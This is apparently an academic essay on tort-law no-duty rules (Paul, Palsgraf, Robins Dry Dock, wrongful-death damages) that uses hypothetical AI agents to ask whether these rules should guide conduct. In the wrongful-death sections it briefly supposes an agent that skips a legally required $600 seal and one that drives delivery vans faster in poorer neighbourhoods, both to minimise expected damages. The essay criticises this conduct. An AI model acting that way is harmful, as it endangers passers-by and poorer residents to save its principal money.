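In January 2014 Parminder Singh Paul collapsed in the street while shopping with his daughters, aged 9 and 12, and died of a heart attack. The girls alleged that a hospital had carelessly failed to examine his coronary arteries 14 months earlier, and that seeing him die had made them mentally ill. The court heard their case with two others. In one, parents had watched their young daughter die of a lung disease that doctors had missed. In the other, a mother came home to find her 20-year-old daughter dead of pneumonia, and later discovered that her own phone had recorded her daughter's last breaths.

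English law allows a close relative to claim for psychiatric illness caused by seeing an accident or its immediate aftermath. In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (Leggatt and Rose, 2024), the court refused, by six to one, to extend this to deaths from an illness that a doctor had failed to diagnose or treat.

Leggatt and Rose reasoned partly that it would be hard to decide which relatives could claim after an illness. An accident happens at a particular time and place, so a judge can usually tell who was there, but an illness can last for minutes or weeks, and relatives may see anything from mild symptoms to a terrible death. They also thought it unfair to compensate a daughter who sees a parent's heart attack when the law gives nothing to a mother who identifies her child's body in a mortuary after a road accident.

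Those comparisons don't help a doctor decide whether to order a test. The line may also be unclear. A *Modern Law Review* note summarised in Inner Temple Library's *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* (2025) argues that the accident requirement is less certain than the majority suggested. Lord Burrows, who dissented, would have treated the patient's death as the relevant event. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary of *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), he objected that the majority's approach would exclude relatives in virtually all cases of medical negligence. Even Burrows thought that judges could not realistically adopt the simplest solution, a duty wherever such illness was foreseeable, because of the fear of a flood of claims.

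Leggatt and Rose, in the majority, also did not want the risk of being sued by relatives to complicate a hospital's decisions about who may sit with a dying patient. That risk would disappear without courts, but a similar problem would remain. An AI agent that managed hospital visits and tried to minimise the trauma of witnessing death might keep families out altogether, which could be cruel to the patient and to relatives who want to be there. The relatives' shock is one consideration among several, and they are often the best judges of whether to risk it.

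The reason about the doctor's role is different because it would still count if nobody could sue. Leggatt and Rose held that a doctor's responsibilities, and the purposes of medical care, do not extend to shielding a patient's family from the experience of seeing the patient die. They described that experience as "a vicissitude of life", and said that doctors treating a patient need not have in mind relatives whom the sight might harm. This reason denies a duty in the sense that Goldberg and Zipursky call primary, because it concerns what doctors need not watch out for.

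The reason has some merit as guidance. Suppose an AI agent decides which of two equally sick patients gets the next available heart scan. One is a father of two young daughters, and the other lives alone. If the agent counts the trauma to witnesses, the father goes first, and people without families regularly wait longer. Many people would find that unfair, so a hospital could reasonably tell the agent to consider only the patients. The agent would still owe both patients proper care, and scanning the father in time would also protect his daughters.

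But the limit doesn't exclude relatives in every case. Leggatt and Rose left open whether a doctor who carelessly sends home a patient with a dangerous infection owes a duty to the rest of the household, and noted that doctors have a wider responsibility for public health when a disease is infectious. They also tied their view to "the current state of our society", so it could change. The limit also depends on what the service is for. An agent that advises on a patient's heart can leave the family's shock out of its decision about a scan, but if a hospice uses an agent to prepare families for a death, their distress is part of the agent's job.

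## Limits that say nobody was wronged: Palsgraf and Robins Dry Dock

Leggatt and Rose's point about what doctors are responsible for stood out because it did not depend on courts. Two American decisions from the late 1920s, Palsgraf and Robins Dry Dock, rest almost entirely on a reason of that kind. In each, the judges held that the defendant had wronged somebody else, if anybody, so the claimant had no grounds to sue. If any no-duty rule guides how people should act, as well as whom judges should compensate, it should be one of the rules from these cases.

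### A parcel of fireworks

Helen Palsgraf had bought a ticket and was standing on a Long Island Railroad platform when another train began to pull out. A man carrying a small parcel wrapped in newspaper jumped aboard and seemed about to fall, so one guard reached out to help him in while another pushed him from behind. The parcel fell onto the rails. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit Palsgraf.

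A jury found for Palsgraf and an intermediate court agreed, but New York's highest court dismissed her claim by four votes to three in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co* (1928). Thirteen judges considered the case in all, and Prosser (1953), in *Palsgraf Revisited*, counted seven on her side.

Cardozo, writing for the majority, reasoned that nothing about a fifteen-inch parcel wrapped in newspaper suggested to the guards that dropping it could hurt someone far down the platform. At worst they were careless with the passenger's property. Even if a guard had thrown the parcel down on purpose, he would have had no reason to think it endangered Palsgraf. She was therefore relying on a wrong to another person, and Cardozo held that a negligence claimant must show a wrong to herself. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Lawyers now say that Palsgraf was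 not a "foreseeable plaintiff", meaning someone a reasonable actor would have seen was at risk.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably. In his view, someone who drives recklessly down Broadway wrongs the public, whether the car hits another or misses it by an inch. Once the guards had been careless towards anybody, he would have made the railroad pay everyone their carelessness injured, within the limits of proximate cause. He admitted that the law stops tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." For example, when a railroad's carelessness started a fire that burned two neighbouring houses, New York law let the owner of the first house to burn recover, but not the owner of the second.

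The judges disagreed about who should be compensated afterwards, but on either view the guards had reason to be careful with the parcel and no reason to think about the scales. Andrews did not claim that an average person would have expected the parcel to hurt someone so far away.

Andrews's limit is plainly a rule for courts. A railroad deciding whether to fit spark guards to its engines should count both houses, because the same fire could burn both. But Cardozo's reason would still apply if no court could hear a claim, because a danger that nobody could have noticed gives nobody a reason to act differently. Hand's formula gives the same answer, since it uses the probability that a reasonable person would estimate from the information available, and for an injury to Palsgraf that was close to zero. So Cardozo's limit in *Palsgraf* is a sound guide to conduct, although it adds little for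 anyone who has already estimated the risks properly.

### Owed to someone, or to everyone

Cardozo's opinion has become the central text for scholars who think that duties in tort are relational. Ernest Weinrib, a leading defender of this view, argues that a judgment takes money from one particular person and gives it to another, so it needs a reason that connects the two. Carelessness with a passenger's parcel may show that the railroad behaved badly, but it does not show why Palsgraf should have the railroad's money. Weinrib concludes that the defendant's duty and the claimant's right must belong to the same relationship. In *Does Tort Law Have a Future?*, Weinrib (2000) warned that the two-party lawsuit could otherwise keep its form but lose its meaning.

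Zipursky relies more on how judges and lawyers reason. He and Goldberg describe tort law as a set of instructions about how to treat other people that also gives those who are mistreated a way to obtain satisfaction. In *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (2009), Zipursky counted 47 states whose courts gave foreseeability a significant role in deciding whether there was a duty, although the *Restatement* had removed it from that decision. New York was one of the three states where foreseeability's role was less clear, because its highest court had been retreating from foreseeability since the 1970s. According to Steenson, Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska have adopted the *Restatement*'s approach, while Delaware, Indiana and Kansas have rejected it.

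Goldberg and Zipursky also claim support from the legal philosopher Hart. He distinguished an outsider, who uses a legal rule to predict what officials will do, from an insider, who accepts the rule as a standard for his own behaviour. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that anyone who takes the insider's view of tort law will see that it contains relational duties, which are owed to particular people. Kelly replies in *The Third Restatement and the Jurisprudential Evolution of Duty* that they misunderstand Hart, whose theory gives no more support to relational duties than to duties owed to society.

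Kelly seems right about this. A motorist can sincerely accept a speed limit as binding without deciding whether she owes that duty to the pedestrians on the next corner or to the public in general. Taking duties seriously is compatible with either Cardozo's view or Andrews's. It does rule out the cynic's view that a duty is only a price, but Andrews did not hold that view.

*What is a Tort?*, a 2026 *Harvard Law Review* article, makes a more damaging criticism. It imagines a contractor working beside a building that appears, after an exhaustive search of the records, to belong only to Alma. He carelessly destroys it, and a second owner, Bessie, turns up. Surely he must compensate Bessie too, although he could not have owed care to someone he had no way of discovering. Relational theorists can answer that "whoever owns this building" was foreseeable. The article finds this strained, because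 a hidden owner does not affect what one may do. For example, a developer who wants to blast near a house may go ahead with the consent of the only owner she can find.

If the article is right, a defendant can owe compensation to someone they could not have considered when deciding how to act. This is the reverse of *Ultramares*, where the accountants could foresee the danger to lenders but did not have to pay for it. But the article agrees with Cardozo about how duties guide conduct. It treats a duty, in the ordinary sense of a standard for behaviour, as depending largely or entirely on the evidence available to the person acting. Bessie may be entitled to compensation from the contractor, but before the accident the risk to her could not have given him any extra reason to be careful.

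### An agent that knows what is in the parcel

Palsgraf asked the court to rehear the case. In a short second ruling, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals answered that even if she had been nearer, nobody could reasonably have foreseen injury from a falling package "not known to contain explosives". That qualification matters for AI agents because they may know much more than a guard on a platform. The judges weren't considering such a case, so what follows is an inference from their reasoning.

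Suppose an AI agent controls the doors and departures at a station, and a man with a parcel is running for a train. The agent can hold the train for 30 seconds, which costs $40 in delays, or let him squeeze through the closing doors, with a 1 per cent chance that he drops the parcel. If the agent knows only that such parcels are usually worth about $100, the expected damage is $1, and it should not hold the train to protect the parcel. Now suppose a scanner at the entrance has identified fireworks in the parcel. If one fall in ten would set them off, and an explosion would do $300,000 of harm to people on the platform, the expected harm is $300, and the agent should hold the train. Everyone within reach of the blast, including a woman standing by the scales, is now a foreseeable plaintiff.

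Cardozo's test refers to ordinary vigilance, but it does not excuse an agent from considering a danger it knows about because an ordinary guard would have missed it. His argument was that the guards had no warning, and an agent with the scanner's result has been warned.

The agent doesn't need to know the victims' names. Weinrib accepts that it didn't matter whether the guards could have foreseen danger to Palsgraf as an identified individual. Courts have allowed claims by people the defendant never met. Delaware's Supreme Court first rejected a claim by a worker's wife who said that her husband had brought asbestos home on his clothes. Nine years later, Steenson reports, it allowed such claims against employers who had failed to warn the people who washed the clothes. An employer knows that someone washes a worker's clothes, even if it doesn't know who.

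How hard an agent should look for such people depends partly on how burdensome the search is. As Zipursky notes, the *Restatement* recognises that reasonable care sometimes requires finding out more about a risk. The search may take a person hours, but an agent may be able to check a database for a fraction of a cent, and then it has little excuse for not checking. Automation doesn't reduce every harm a search can do, though. Opening every passenger's parcel would be a serious intrusion, however quickly a machine could do it.

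Zipursky also points out that juries traditionally treat foreseeability as a yes-or-no question. They ask whether one could fairly expect a person in the defendant's position to anticipate the danger, and they consider how much care was necessary only if the answer is yes. The *Restatement* instead uses the term "foreseeable likelihood", which comes in degrees. The yes-or-no version suits people, who can't keep many remote dangers in mind, better than it suits an agent, which can give each danger a small probability and continue with its task. Andrews discussed a nursemaid ten blocks from an explosion who is so startled that she drops a baby. An agent should not treat that chain of events as likely merely because it can imagine it.

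A different rule limits which foreseeable injuries a careless person must pay for. In a standard example that Zipursky repeats, a father gives his child a loaded gun and she drops it on someone's foot. He was careless because the gun might fire, so he is not liable for the bruised foot, even though it was foreseeable. The rule helps a court connect an injury with the fault, but someone deciding whether to hand a child a heavy object should still weigh the small risk of a bruised foot.

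### The charterers of the *Bjornefjord*

In 1917 the steamship *Bjornefjord* was under a time charter, in which the owner keeps possession of a ship while someone else pays to use it. The charter required regular visits to a dry dock and suspended the hire payments during them. During one visit, the Robins Dry Dock company carelessly damaged the propeller, and replacing it kept the ship out of service for the first two weeks of August. The company settled with the owners, but the charterers sued for their own loss of use and won in two courts. Holmes (1927) reversed those decisions for the US Supreme Court in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*. He wrote that the damage to the propeller was "no wrong" to the charterers, only to its owners.

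Holmes mentioned that the dry dock company had not known of the charter when it damaged the propeller. If that was his reason, the case is like *Palsgraf*, and a company that knew about a charter would have to take the charterers into account. But ships are commonly chartered, and Newman (2013), in *American Petroleum and Transport v. City of New York*, thought the company could probably have foreseen a charter. The charterers also told the company about their contract on August 10, while the ship was still out of service. Holmes nevertheless wrote that whether the company did its work promptly or slowly was "the business of the owners and of nobody else".

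Later courts turned the decision into a much wider rule, under which nobody can recover for economic loss from an accident at sea unless their own property was damaged. Newman said that these courts had read too much into the decision, since Holmes discussed only people who lose money through a contract with the victim, but he applied the wider rule because it had become so settled. In his case, a city drawbridge had jammed and trapped a tug and a barge upstream for two and a half days. The vessels' operator lost $28,828 and could not recover it. A federal statute still required whoever ran the bridge to open it promptly, even though the trial court held that the vessels' operator could not sue under it. A bridge keeper who took the ruling as permission to be slow would be breaking that statute, much as the medical examiner in *Lauer* broke the City Charter.

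In 1985 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reconsidered the wider rule and kept it as a "pragmatic restriction" on foreseeability. Such pragmatic reasons mostly concern where courts can draw a line, and they have no more force for a dock worker than the five-mile limit had for an engineer in Porter Ranch. Holmes gave a different reason, which was that the dry dock had not wronged the claimants. His case involved one group of claimants and two weeks of lost use, and no flood of lawsuits was likely.

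### A right to the ship

The philosophers of tort law Peter Benson and Robert Stevens have developed the fullest explanation of why the dry dock did not wrong the charterers. The charterers' contract bound only them and the owners. It entitled them to demand the ship's services from the owners, but gave them no right that strangers keep the ship available. Everyone has to respect ownership, however, so the dry dock infringed the owners' right when it damaged the propeller. The charterers lost the use of the ship, but they had no right to that use as against the dry dock. On this account, causing a loss is not by itself a wrong, however large and foreseeable the loss is.

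The account explains a distinction that a concern about floodgates would not. Under a demise charter, the person hiring the ship takes it over almost completely, and American courts treat that person as an owner who can recover lost profits. A time charterer can't recover them. The two charterers differ in their right to the ship, not in the number of claims, since each case involves one charterer with much the same kind of loss.

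European codes express a similar idea more directly. *What is a Tort?* cites the Italian Civil Code, which requires compensation for "unjust damage". Italian lawyers usually say that a loss counts as damage only if it infringes a right or another protected interest. The German code lists life, limb, health, freedom, property and other rights. The paper rejects Cardozo's view that the defendant must have mistreated the claimant, but it keeps the requirement of a right. So one can accept the rights account of *Robins* and still disagree with *Palsgraf*.

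One objection to this account is that saying the charterers lost because they had no right against strangers may only restate the result. Benson and Stevens can reply that strangers never agreed to the charter, and would otherwise acquire new obligations whenever two other people signed a contract. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Holmes himself noted that deliberately causing someone to break a contract can be a tort, so contracts do have some protection against outsiders. Benson and Stevens still need to explain why that protection doesn't extend to careless interference.

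The rights account passes the sorting question, because whether one person has wronged another doesn't depend on there being a court. It is harder to say how a dry dock should act under that account. Suppose the *Bjornefjord*'s services were worth $3,000 a day on the open market and the charterers paid $2,000, gaining $1,000 a day. Two weeks out of service would cost the owners $28,000 in hire and the charterers $14,000. A new propeller would cost the owners another $8,000. The dry dock could remove a 1 per cent risk of the accident by spending $450 on a better cradle. The owners' expected loss of $360 is too small to justify the cradle, but adding the charterers' expected loss of $140 brings the total to $500, which is more than the cradle costs.

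If the owners had been running the ship, they would have borne the whole $50,000 loss, and the dry dock would have needed the cradle on any view. The ship would be idle for the same two weeks in either case. A dry dock that doesn't know of a charter can't tell whether the ship's earnings are divided between owners and charterers, so it has to apply one standard to chartered and unchartered ships alike. If most ships aren't on charter, that standard will usually include the cradle. The charterers' lack of a right can affect the dry dock's decision only once it knows about them.

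### One firm's loss, another firm's gain

Economists explain the rule against recovery without mentioning rights, using an argument the legal scholar William Bishop developed in the early 1980s. When a bridge closes and diners eat elsewhere, one restaurant loses trade but its rivals gain it. The claimant's private loss is therefore larger than the social loss, which is everyone's losses minus everyone's gains. If careless people had to pay the whole private loss, they would spend too much on precautions.

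*Byrd v. English*, a 1903 Georgia decision that Holmes relied on and Newman summarises, shows how this might work. Excavators damaged an electricity company's underground lines, and a printing firm lost power for several hours. The court held that the excavators had wronged the electricity company but not the printer. Suppose the printer lost a $10,000 job that would have cost it $6,000 in paper, ink and overtime, leaving it $4,000 worse off. But a rival with idle presses takes the job, spends $6,500 on it and makes $3,500. The customer pays another $200 for delivery.

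| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Printer without power | –$4,000 |
| Rival with idle presses | +$3,500 |
| Customer | –$200 |
| Everyone together | –$700 |

We can leave aside the damaged lines and the electricity company's other customers, and assume that digging by hand would cost $200 and remove a one-in-ten risk of the accident. If the excavators had to pay for the printer's loss, they would face $400 in expected damages and would dig by hand. But they would be spending $200 to prevent an expected social loss of $70.

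The result depends heavily on rivals having idle presses. If every press in town is busy and the job is the programme for a concert that night, nobody prints it. The printer still loses $4,000, but no rival gains, and a customer who would have paid up to $13,000 for the programmes loses $3,000 of value. The social loss is now $7,000, more than the printer's own loss, and digging by hand is well worth $200. If printers keep extra presses because careless excavators often cut the power, the cost of those presses is also part of the harm that carelessness does.

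The argument also doesn't justify ignoring the loss altogether. In the first version the social loss was $700, and a rule of no liability gives the excavators no reason to consider even that. Zero is closer to $700 than $4,000 is, as a defender of Bishop's approach would point out, but the same reasoning fails for the concert programmes.

The argument also fits the law badly in one respect. If the excavators had cut a cable belonging to the printer, the printer could have claimed its lost profit along with the cost of repairs, even though the rival would have gained just as much. Courts don't normally subtract a rival's gain when they award lost profits to someone whose property the defendant has damaged. The rights account explains this, because the printer has a right to its own cable.

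There was probably little to subtract from the charterers' loss in the case of the *Bjornefjord*. German submarines were sinking merchant ships in large numbers in the summer of 1917, so few other vessels can have been idle. Some cargo probably waited while the ship spent two more weeks in dock.

### Winning a customer from a rival

Neither explanation would require an agent to avoid every loss that goes uncompensated, which matters because ordinary competition causes such losses. Suppose an AI agent sets prices for a firm that sells water filters. A rival sells 1,000 filters a month at $10 each, at a cost of $7 each, and so makes $3,000 a month. The agent finds a better supplier, which lets its firm sell the same filter for $9 at a cost of $5, and all the rival's customers switch. The rival loses its $3,000 a month, and nobody compensates it.

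An agent instructed never to cause an uncompensated loss could not lower a price, recommend a better product, or open a shop near an existing one. Such a rule would hurt customers and make the agent useless to its principal. So the fact that someone will lose money, with no legal claim to recover it, can't be enough to rule out an action.

On the rights account, the agent doesn't need to calculate anything, because the rival had no right to its customers, who were free to go elsewhere. On the economic account, the agent adds up the gains and losses. Its firm gains $4,000, the customers save $1,000 and the rival loses $3,000. The net gain of $2,000 comes from the $2 a filter saved by using the better supplier.

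The two accounts give different answers if the agent's firm offers nothing better than its rival. Suppose its filters also cost $7 and sell for $10, but a $1,000 advertising campaign would persuade all the rival's customers to switch. The firm would gain $2,000, the rival would lose $3,000, and the customers would get the same filter at the same price, for a net loss of $1,000. The rights account allows the campaign, but an agent that judged each action by its total effect would refuse to run it.

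The rights account gives more sensible guidance here. No firm could operate if it had to justify every advertisement to its rival, and an agent would struggle to tell which campaigns will only move customers from one firm to another and which will also tell them something useful. Getting the benefits of competition means allowing some competition that turns out to be wasteful. The rights account still rules out lying to customers about the filters, which would infringe their rights, and damaging the rival's warehouse, which would infringe the rival's.

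The justification for taking a rival's customers does not extend to an accident that closes a bridge and cuts off a restaurant, even though the restaurant had no more right to its diners than the rival had to its customers. Diners who leave for a better restaurant are eating where they prefer, whereas a closed bridge stops them from going where they want. Even if they all find another table, they have settled for a second choice, and nobody has received a cheaper or better meal in return.

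### Where the instructions differ

The judges and scholars in this debate were asking when people should pay, so using their explanations as instructions for an AI agent requires a further inference. In the original routing example, an agent following the rights account counts only the bridge and takes the short route. Under the economic account, it also counts any part of the restaurants' loss that other restaurants would not gain, and it takes the detour once that part exceeds 15 per cent.

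The positions reverse when the victim has a right. If an agent planning the excavation knows that the cable belongs to the printer, the rights account gives it reason to count the printer's whole $4,000 loss, which makes digging by hand worthwhile. The economic account would still subtract the rival's profit and so favor using the machine. I doubt the printer would find that persuasive, since the rival's profit does nothing for the printer. An agent should not use a stranger's windfall to excuse damaging someone's property, and its principal would probably owe the full amount anyway.

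That leaves real losses that infringe nobody's right, such as the charterers' two weeks in 1917 or the unprinted concert programmes. On the rights account, an agent that ignores them wrongs no one, but it may still be acting badly. Nobody owns wild bees, and fruit growers have no right that the bees visit their trees. Still, if an agent that schedules crop spraying could save the bees by waiting until evening, without any downside, it would be foolish not to wait. The growers can't demand this of the agent, because they have no right to it, but their lost harvest still matters.

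The rights account limits what the agent owes to particular people, and the agent may need some other reason, such as its principal's own standards, before it spends money to prevent losses that wrong nobody. The restaurants are therefore in a weaker position than Julius Strauss, who fell on the stairs during the New York blackout. Strauss had a right not to suffer bodily injury through someone's carelessness, and the court's fear of too many claims did not take that right away. If a utility told its agent to ignore people like him, it would be telling the agent to wrong them. A haulage company might be ungenerous, and perhaps wasteful, if it told its agent to ignore the restaurants' lost trade, but on the rights account it would not be wronging the restaurants.

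## Wrongful death: care required for a loss that damages leave out

Suppose the fall on the dark stairs had killed Julius Strauss, and a court had let his family sue Con Edison. In most American states, their damages would have left out the largest loss, the rest of Strauss's life. Yet negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to kill each other, so it already makes them guard against a loss that nobody can collect for. This suggests that a no-duty ruling might also be only about payment, but the same comparison provides the best argument against that view.

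### Why killing can cost less than injuring

Under the old common law, a victim's claim ended with the victim's death, and the family had no claim of its own. Nineteenth-century legislatures changed this. Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, describe two kinds of statute. One lets the spouse and children claim for the support they have lost, and the other lets the victim's estate claim for losses such as medical bills and wages lost between the injury and the death. Most states also let the family recover for lost companionship but not for grief, according to an American Law Institute draft that Silverman (2023) quotes.

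Few states allow damages for the pleasure the dead person would have taken in living, which lawyers call hedonic loss. A federal appeals court held in 1979 that only a living person can recover for "life's amenities", as the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Legal Decisions Involving Hedonic Damages* records. Arkansas is an exception, with a 2001 law that lets an estate sue for "loss of life", according to a companion list, *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury*.

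Because damages leave out the victim's own loss from dying, it can be "cheaper for the defendant to kill the plaintiff than to injure him", according to a leading textbook quoted in Geistfeld's *The Principle of Misalignment* (2011). Between 1984 and 1993, New York City juries awarded an average of over $1 million for a death, over $3 million for brain damage and over $500,000 for a herniated disc, though few people would consider a herniated disc half as bad as death. Regulators start from the loss that tort law omits. When Posner and Sunstein wrote, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued each life that a rule would save at $6 million. Posner and Sunstein estimated that their proposed reforms, which included counting the victim's own loss, would at least double the average award.

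One argument for the rule is that damages exist to compensate, and no payment can compensate someone who has died. New York's highest court reasoned similarly about a plaintiff in a coma, who could not be aware of the loss.

### A $600 seal

The default duty of care covers physical harm, and the *Restatement* counts death as physical harm. Suppose an AI agent maintains the steam pipes under a city street. A new seal costs $600 and would remove a one-in-10,000 chance that a pipe bursts and kills a passer-by. Suppose also that the standard of care values a life at $10 million, while the victim's family would win $1.5 million. (All these figures are invented, and the scholars discussed here were writing about people and companies, so applying their arguments to an agent is an inference.)

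Under Hand's formula the new seal is worth $1,000, which is more than its $600 cost, so the company has to fit it. But the new seal reduces the damages the company can expect to pay by only $150. An agent that minimises expected damages saves $450 by leaving the old seal in place, and so skips a precaution that the law requires.

Courts don't publish a figure like the $10 million. Most American judges tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, shows how to turn the answer into a number by solving Hand's formula for the value of a life. If a reasonable person would spend $100 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value of a life is $1 million. By the same method, the $600 seal is worth fitting if a life is worth more than $6 million.

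Cooter proposes that courts also use this method to set damages, and found that the awards would be several times the American average for fatal car accidents. Awards that large would narrow or close the gap. Pressman, in *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter*, likewise wants the person who causes a death to bear a cost that reflects the happiness the victim lost. Unless courts adopt such a proposal, expected damages will be a poor guide to how carefully an agent should treat a risk of death.

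The gap may be even wider than in the example. Geistfeld cites a survey of 89 judges, most of whom were stricter about a risk of serious injury than about a risk of property damage, even when the costs and benefits were the same. He concludes that reasonable care means keeping the burden of a precaution in proportion to the danger, which can require more than the Hand formula does. A jury that agreed might expect the company to fit the seal even if it cost $1,200.

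### Porat's alignment principle

In *Misalignments in Tort Law*, Porat (2011) says that courts normally count the same losses when they set the standard of care as when they award damages. He calls this the alignment principle, a name unrelated to aligning AI systems. In his example, someone can spend 7 on a precaution that prevents an expected 10 of harm to a neighbour's property. Skipping the precaution is negligent and leads to expected damages of 10, so taking it is cheaper. If courts awarded only half the harm, expected damages would fall to 5, and someone who cared only about money would skip the precaution.

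Porat examines five exceptions, or misalignments. The most troubling concerns income. Courts expect drivers to be equally careful in rich and poor neighbourhoods, but they award higher damages to injured people who earned more. Suppose the expected damages are 15 in the rich neighbourhood and 5 in the poor one, and the standard of care requires precautions costing up to 10 in both. A driver who minimises costs will spend 10 on precautions in the rich neighbourhood and no more than 5 in the poor one. An AI agent driving delivery vans on the same principle would learn to drive faster in poorer neighbourhoods.

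Another exception arises when causation is hard to prove. If patients with a serious illness would have had only a 30 per cent chance of recovery with good treatment, none of them can show that a careless doctor probably caused the bad outcome. The doctor therefore never pays damages, even though the standard of care takes the danger to these patients into account. Porat would award damages in proportion to the probability that the carelessness caused the outcome.

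Porat would also reduce damages when careless conduct lowers other risks. A driver rushing a wounded passenger to hospital might add 500 of risk to pedestrians while removing 400 of risk to the passenger. Courts consider both figures when they decide whether the driver was going too fast, but if so, an injured pedestrian recovers in full. Porat would award a fifth of the damages, because the driver added only 100 of risk overall. In other cases, courts find an act negligent only because of its unusual dangers, and then refuse damages when one of its ordinary dangers causes the injury.

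The remaining exception works the opposite way. A precaution that costs 10 might prevent 8 of harm to other people and 7 to the person taking it. Courts compare the 10 with the 8 and find no negligence, although the precaution would prevent 15 of harm in total.

Porat thinks the law should remove all five misalignments if its main aim is to promote social welfare, though he accepts that ideas of justice may explain some of them. He mentions wrongful death only in footnotes, as another misalignment. He adds that some places reduce the gap by awarding the estate the income the victim would have earned had they lived.

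### Is the mismatch a mistake?

Geistfeld thinks the mismatch in death cases is principled. He agrees that nobody should have to pay for a harm outside the duty. But he sees no reason why a harm within the duty must have the same value in assessing damages as in deciding how much care to take. If the two values had to match, paying damages would be as good a way to comply as taking care, and people could choose whichever was cheaper.

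That choice is unacceptable when money can't repair the harm. Courts have long been willing to forbid conduct, rather than award damages afterwards, when a payment could not replace what the claimant stood to lose. They can't forbid driving merely because it might kill someone, so they require drivers to take reasonable care. Geistfeld extends the point to serious injuries, citing old California and Wisconsin opinions in which judges observed that no sane person would change places with a badly injured man for a roomful of gold.

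Geistfeld also argues that companies should spend on safety what they save on damages. If damages could make up for a death, a steam company that left the risk in place would expect to pay $1,000 in damages instead of $150. He calls such savings a windfall and thinks the standard of care can recover them by requiring more precautions than a cost-benefit comparison would.

Geistfeld concedes that judges hardly ever discuss any of this, so his principle is an interpretation of what they have done. But judges developed negligence law during a surge of fatal industrial accidents, and it would be odd if they had meant employers and railways to ignore the value of the lives at risk. Porat replies that he can't see how misalignment could be a principle, as if a mismatch had some special value. That is a fair complaint about the name, but Geistfeld's underlying principle is that preventing an irreparable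 injury is better than paying for it. The mismatch between the care required and the damages is a consequence of that principle.

Coleman rejects the question. In *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (Coleman, 2012), he argues that tort law is "not a pricing system" and that duty, breach, causation and harm fit together because they jointly justify giving the claimant a power to demand repair from the defendant. On his view, they don't all have to value the harm equally. A victim's wealth is no reason to owe them more care, but compensation has to replace what they lost, and a high earner loses more income. A pedestrian injured by a reckless driver can also demand full repair even if the driving helped somebody else.

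Coleman doesn't discuss why wrongful-death awards leave out the victim's own loss, but his account fits that rule well. A dead victim can't exercise a power to demand repair, but that doesn't reduce the care they were owed while alive. Coleman also points out that a mismatch doesn't always change behaviour. If damages are 5 instead of 10, a self-interested person will still take a precaution that costs 3. With the steam pipe, an agent that minimises damages makes the wrong choice only about precautions that cost between $150 and $1,000. But within that range, Porat's warning about incentives is right, whatever one thinks of his theory of tort law.

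### What punitive damages are for

Geistfeld relies on punitive damages and, for the worst cases, criminal liability for negligence to stop people from treating ordinary damages as a price. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld a large punitive award on the basis that Ford had judged it cheaper to pay victims than to fix a defective car. Someone who merely fails to notice a danger pays only ordinary damages, while people who deliberately or recklessly disregard the safety of others can be punished even if they intend to pay for the results.

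Priel, by contrast, relied on economists who think punitive damages make up for victims who never sue. Geistfeld would punish even a company that expected every victim to sue and win. *Grimshaw* doesn't settle which of them is right, because the court also gave deterrence as a main purpose of punitive damages. A company that kills people may need extra deterrence even if every family sues, because ordinary damages leave out most of the loss.

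Porat objects that courts don't routinely impose punitive damages or criminal liability in the cases he discusses. Some states don't allow punitive damages for wrongful death. Geistfeld answers that prosecutors can charge criminally negligent homicide. He adds that conduct that could kill someone could usually also maim someone, so the company still risks a punitive award to an injured survivor.

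An agent that minimises costs would fit the $600 seal only if juries punished often enough. If they added $20 million to one award in four for deaths like the passer-by's, the average award would be $6.5 million and the expected damages $650, so the agent would fit the seal. If they did so in only one case in ten, the expected damages would be $350, and it would not. Under Geistfeld's account, the company has to fit the seal in both cases. A company that had told its agent to minimise damages would also struggle to present the old seal as an oversight, since the agent's records might contain the comparison between $150 and $600.

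### Losses outside the duty

So far, Geistfeld's argument supports the idea that people can owe care for a loss that nobody pays for. But he thinks this is true only of losses that the duty covers. When a driver might hit a pedestrian, the standard of care includes the full value of the pedestrian's life. But in a state that limits emotional distress claims to people who were in physical danger themselves, the standard leaves out the foreseeable distress of the pedestrian's friends who were safely at home. If the pedestrian ran a small business, it also leaves out the wages that the five employees would lose.

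Suppose the worn seal threatened no one's life, but a burst pipe would close the street and cost nearby shops $10 million in trade that no other shop would gain. On Geistfeld's account, the steam company's position would be very different.

| Result of a burst pipe | Expected harm | Amount counted in the standard of care | Expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passer-by dies | $1,000 | $1,000 | $150 |
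| Shops lose $10 million in trade | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Courts could instead have adopted the duty to the whole world that Andrews proposed in *Palsgraf*, and used proximate cause to limit who could recover. The steam company would then have to count the shops' lost trade when deciding whether to fit the seal, even if the shops could never sue. English judges used to reject claims for pure economic loss as too remote, but American courts have mostly said that there is no duty. Geistfeld considers the no-duty rule inefficient because it leaves real social costs out of the standard of care, and he uses it as evidence that judges were not trying to make tort law efficient.

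This is the best doctrinal argument that no-duty rules limit what people must do. Wrongful death shows that the law can require care for a loss without awarding damages for it, so when judges say that a loss lies outside the duty, they appear to be doing more than denying damages. The argument works whatever their reason was, because a court that refuses a duty for fear of too many lawsuits removes the shops' trade from the standard of care just as completely as a court that finds no wrong. The sorting question can show that a court's reason gives nobody grounds to ignore a loss, but it can't bring that loss back within the tort duty.

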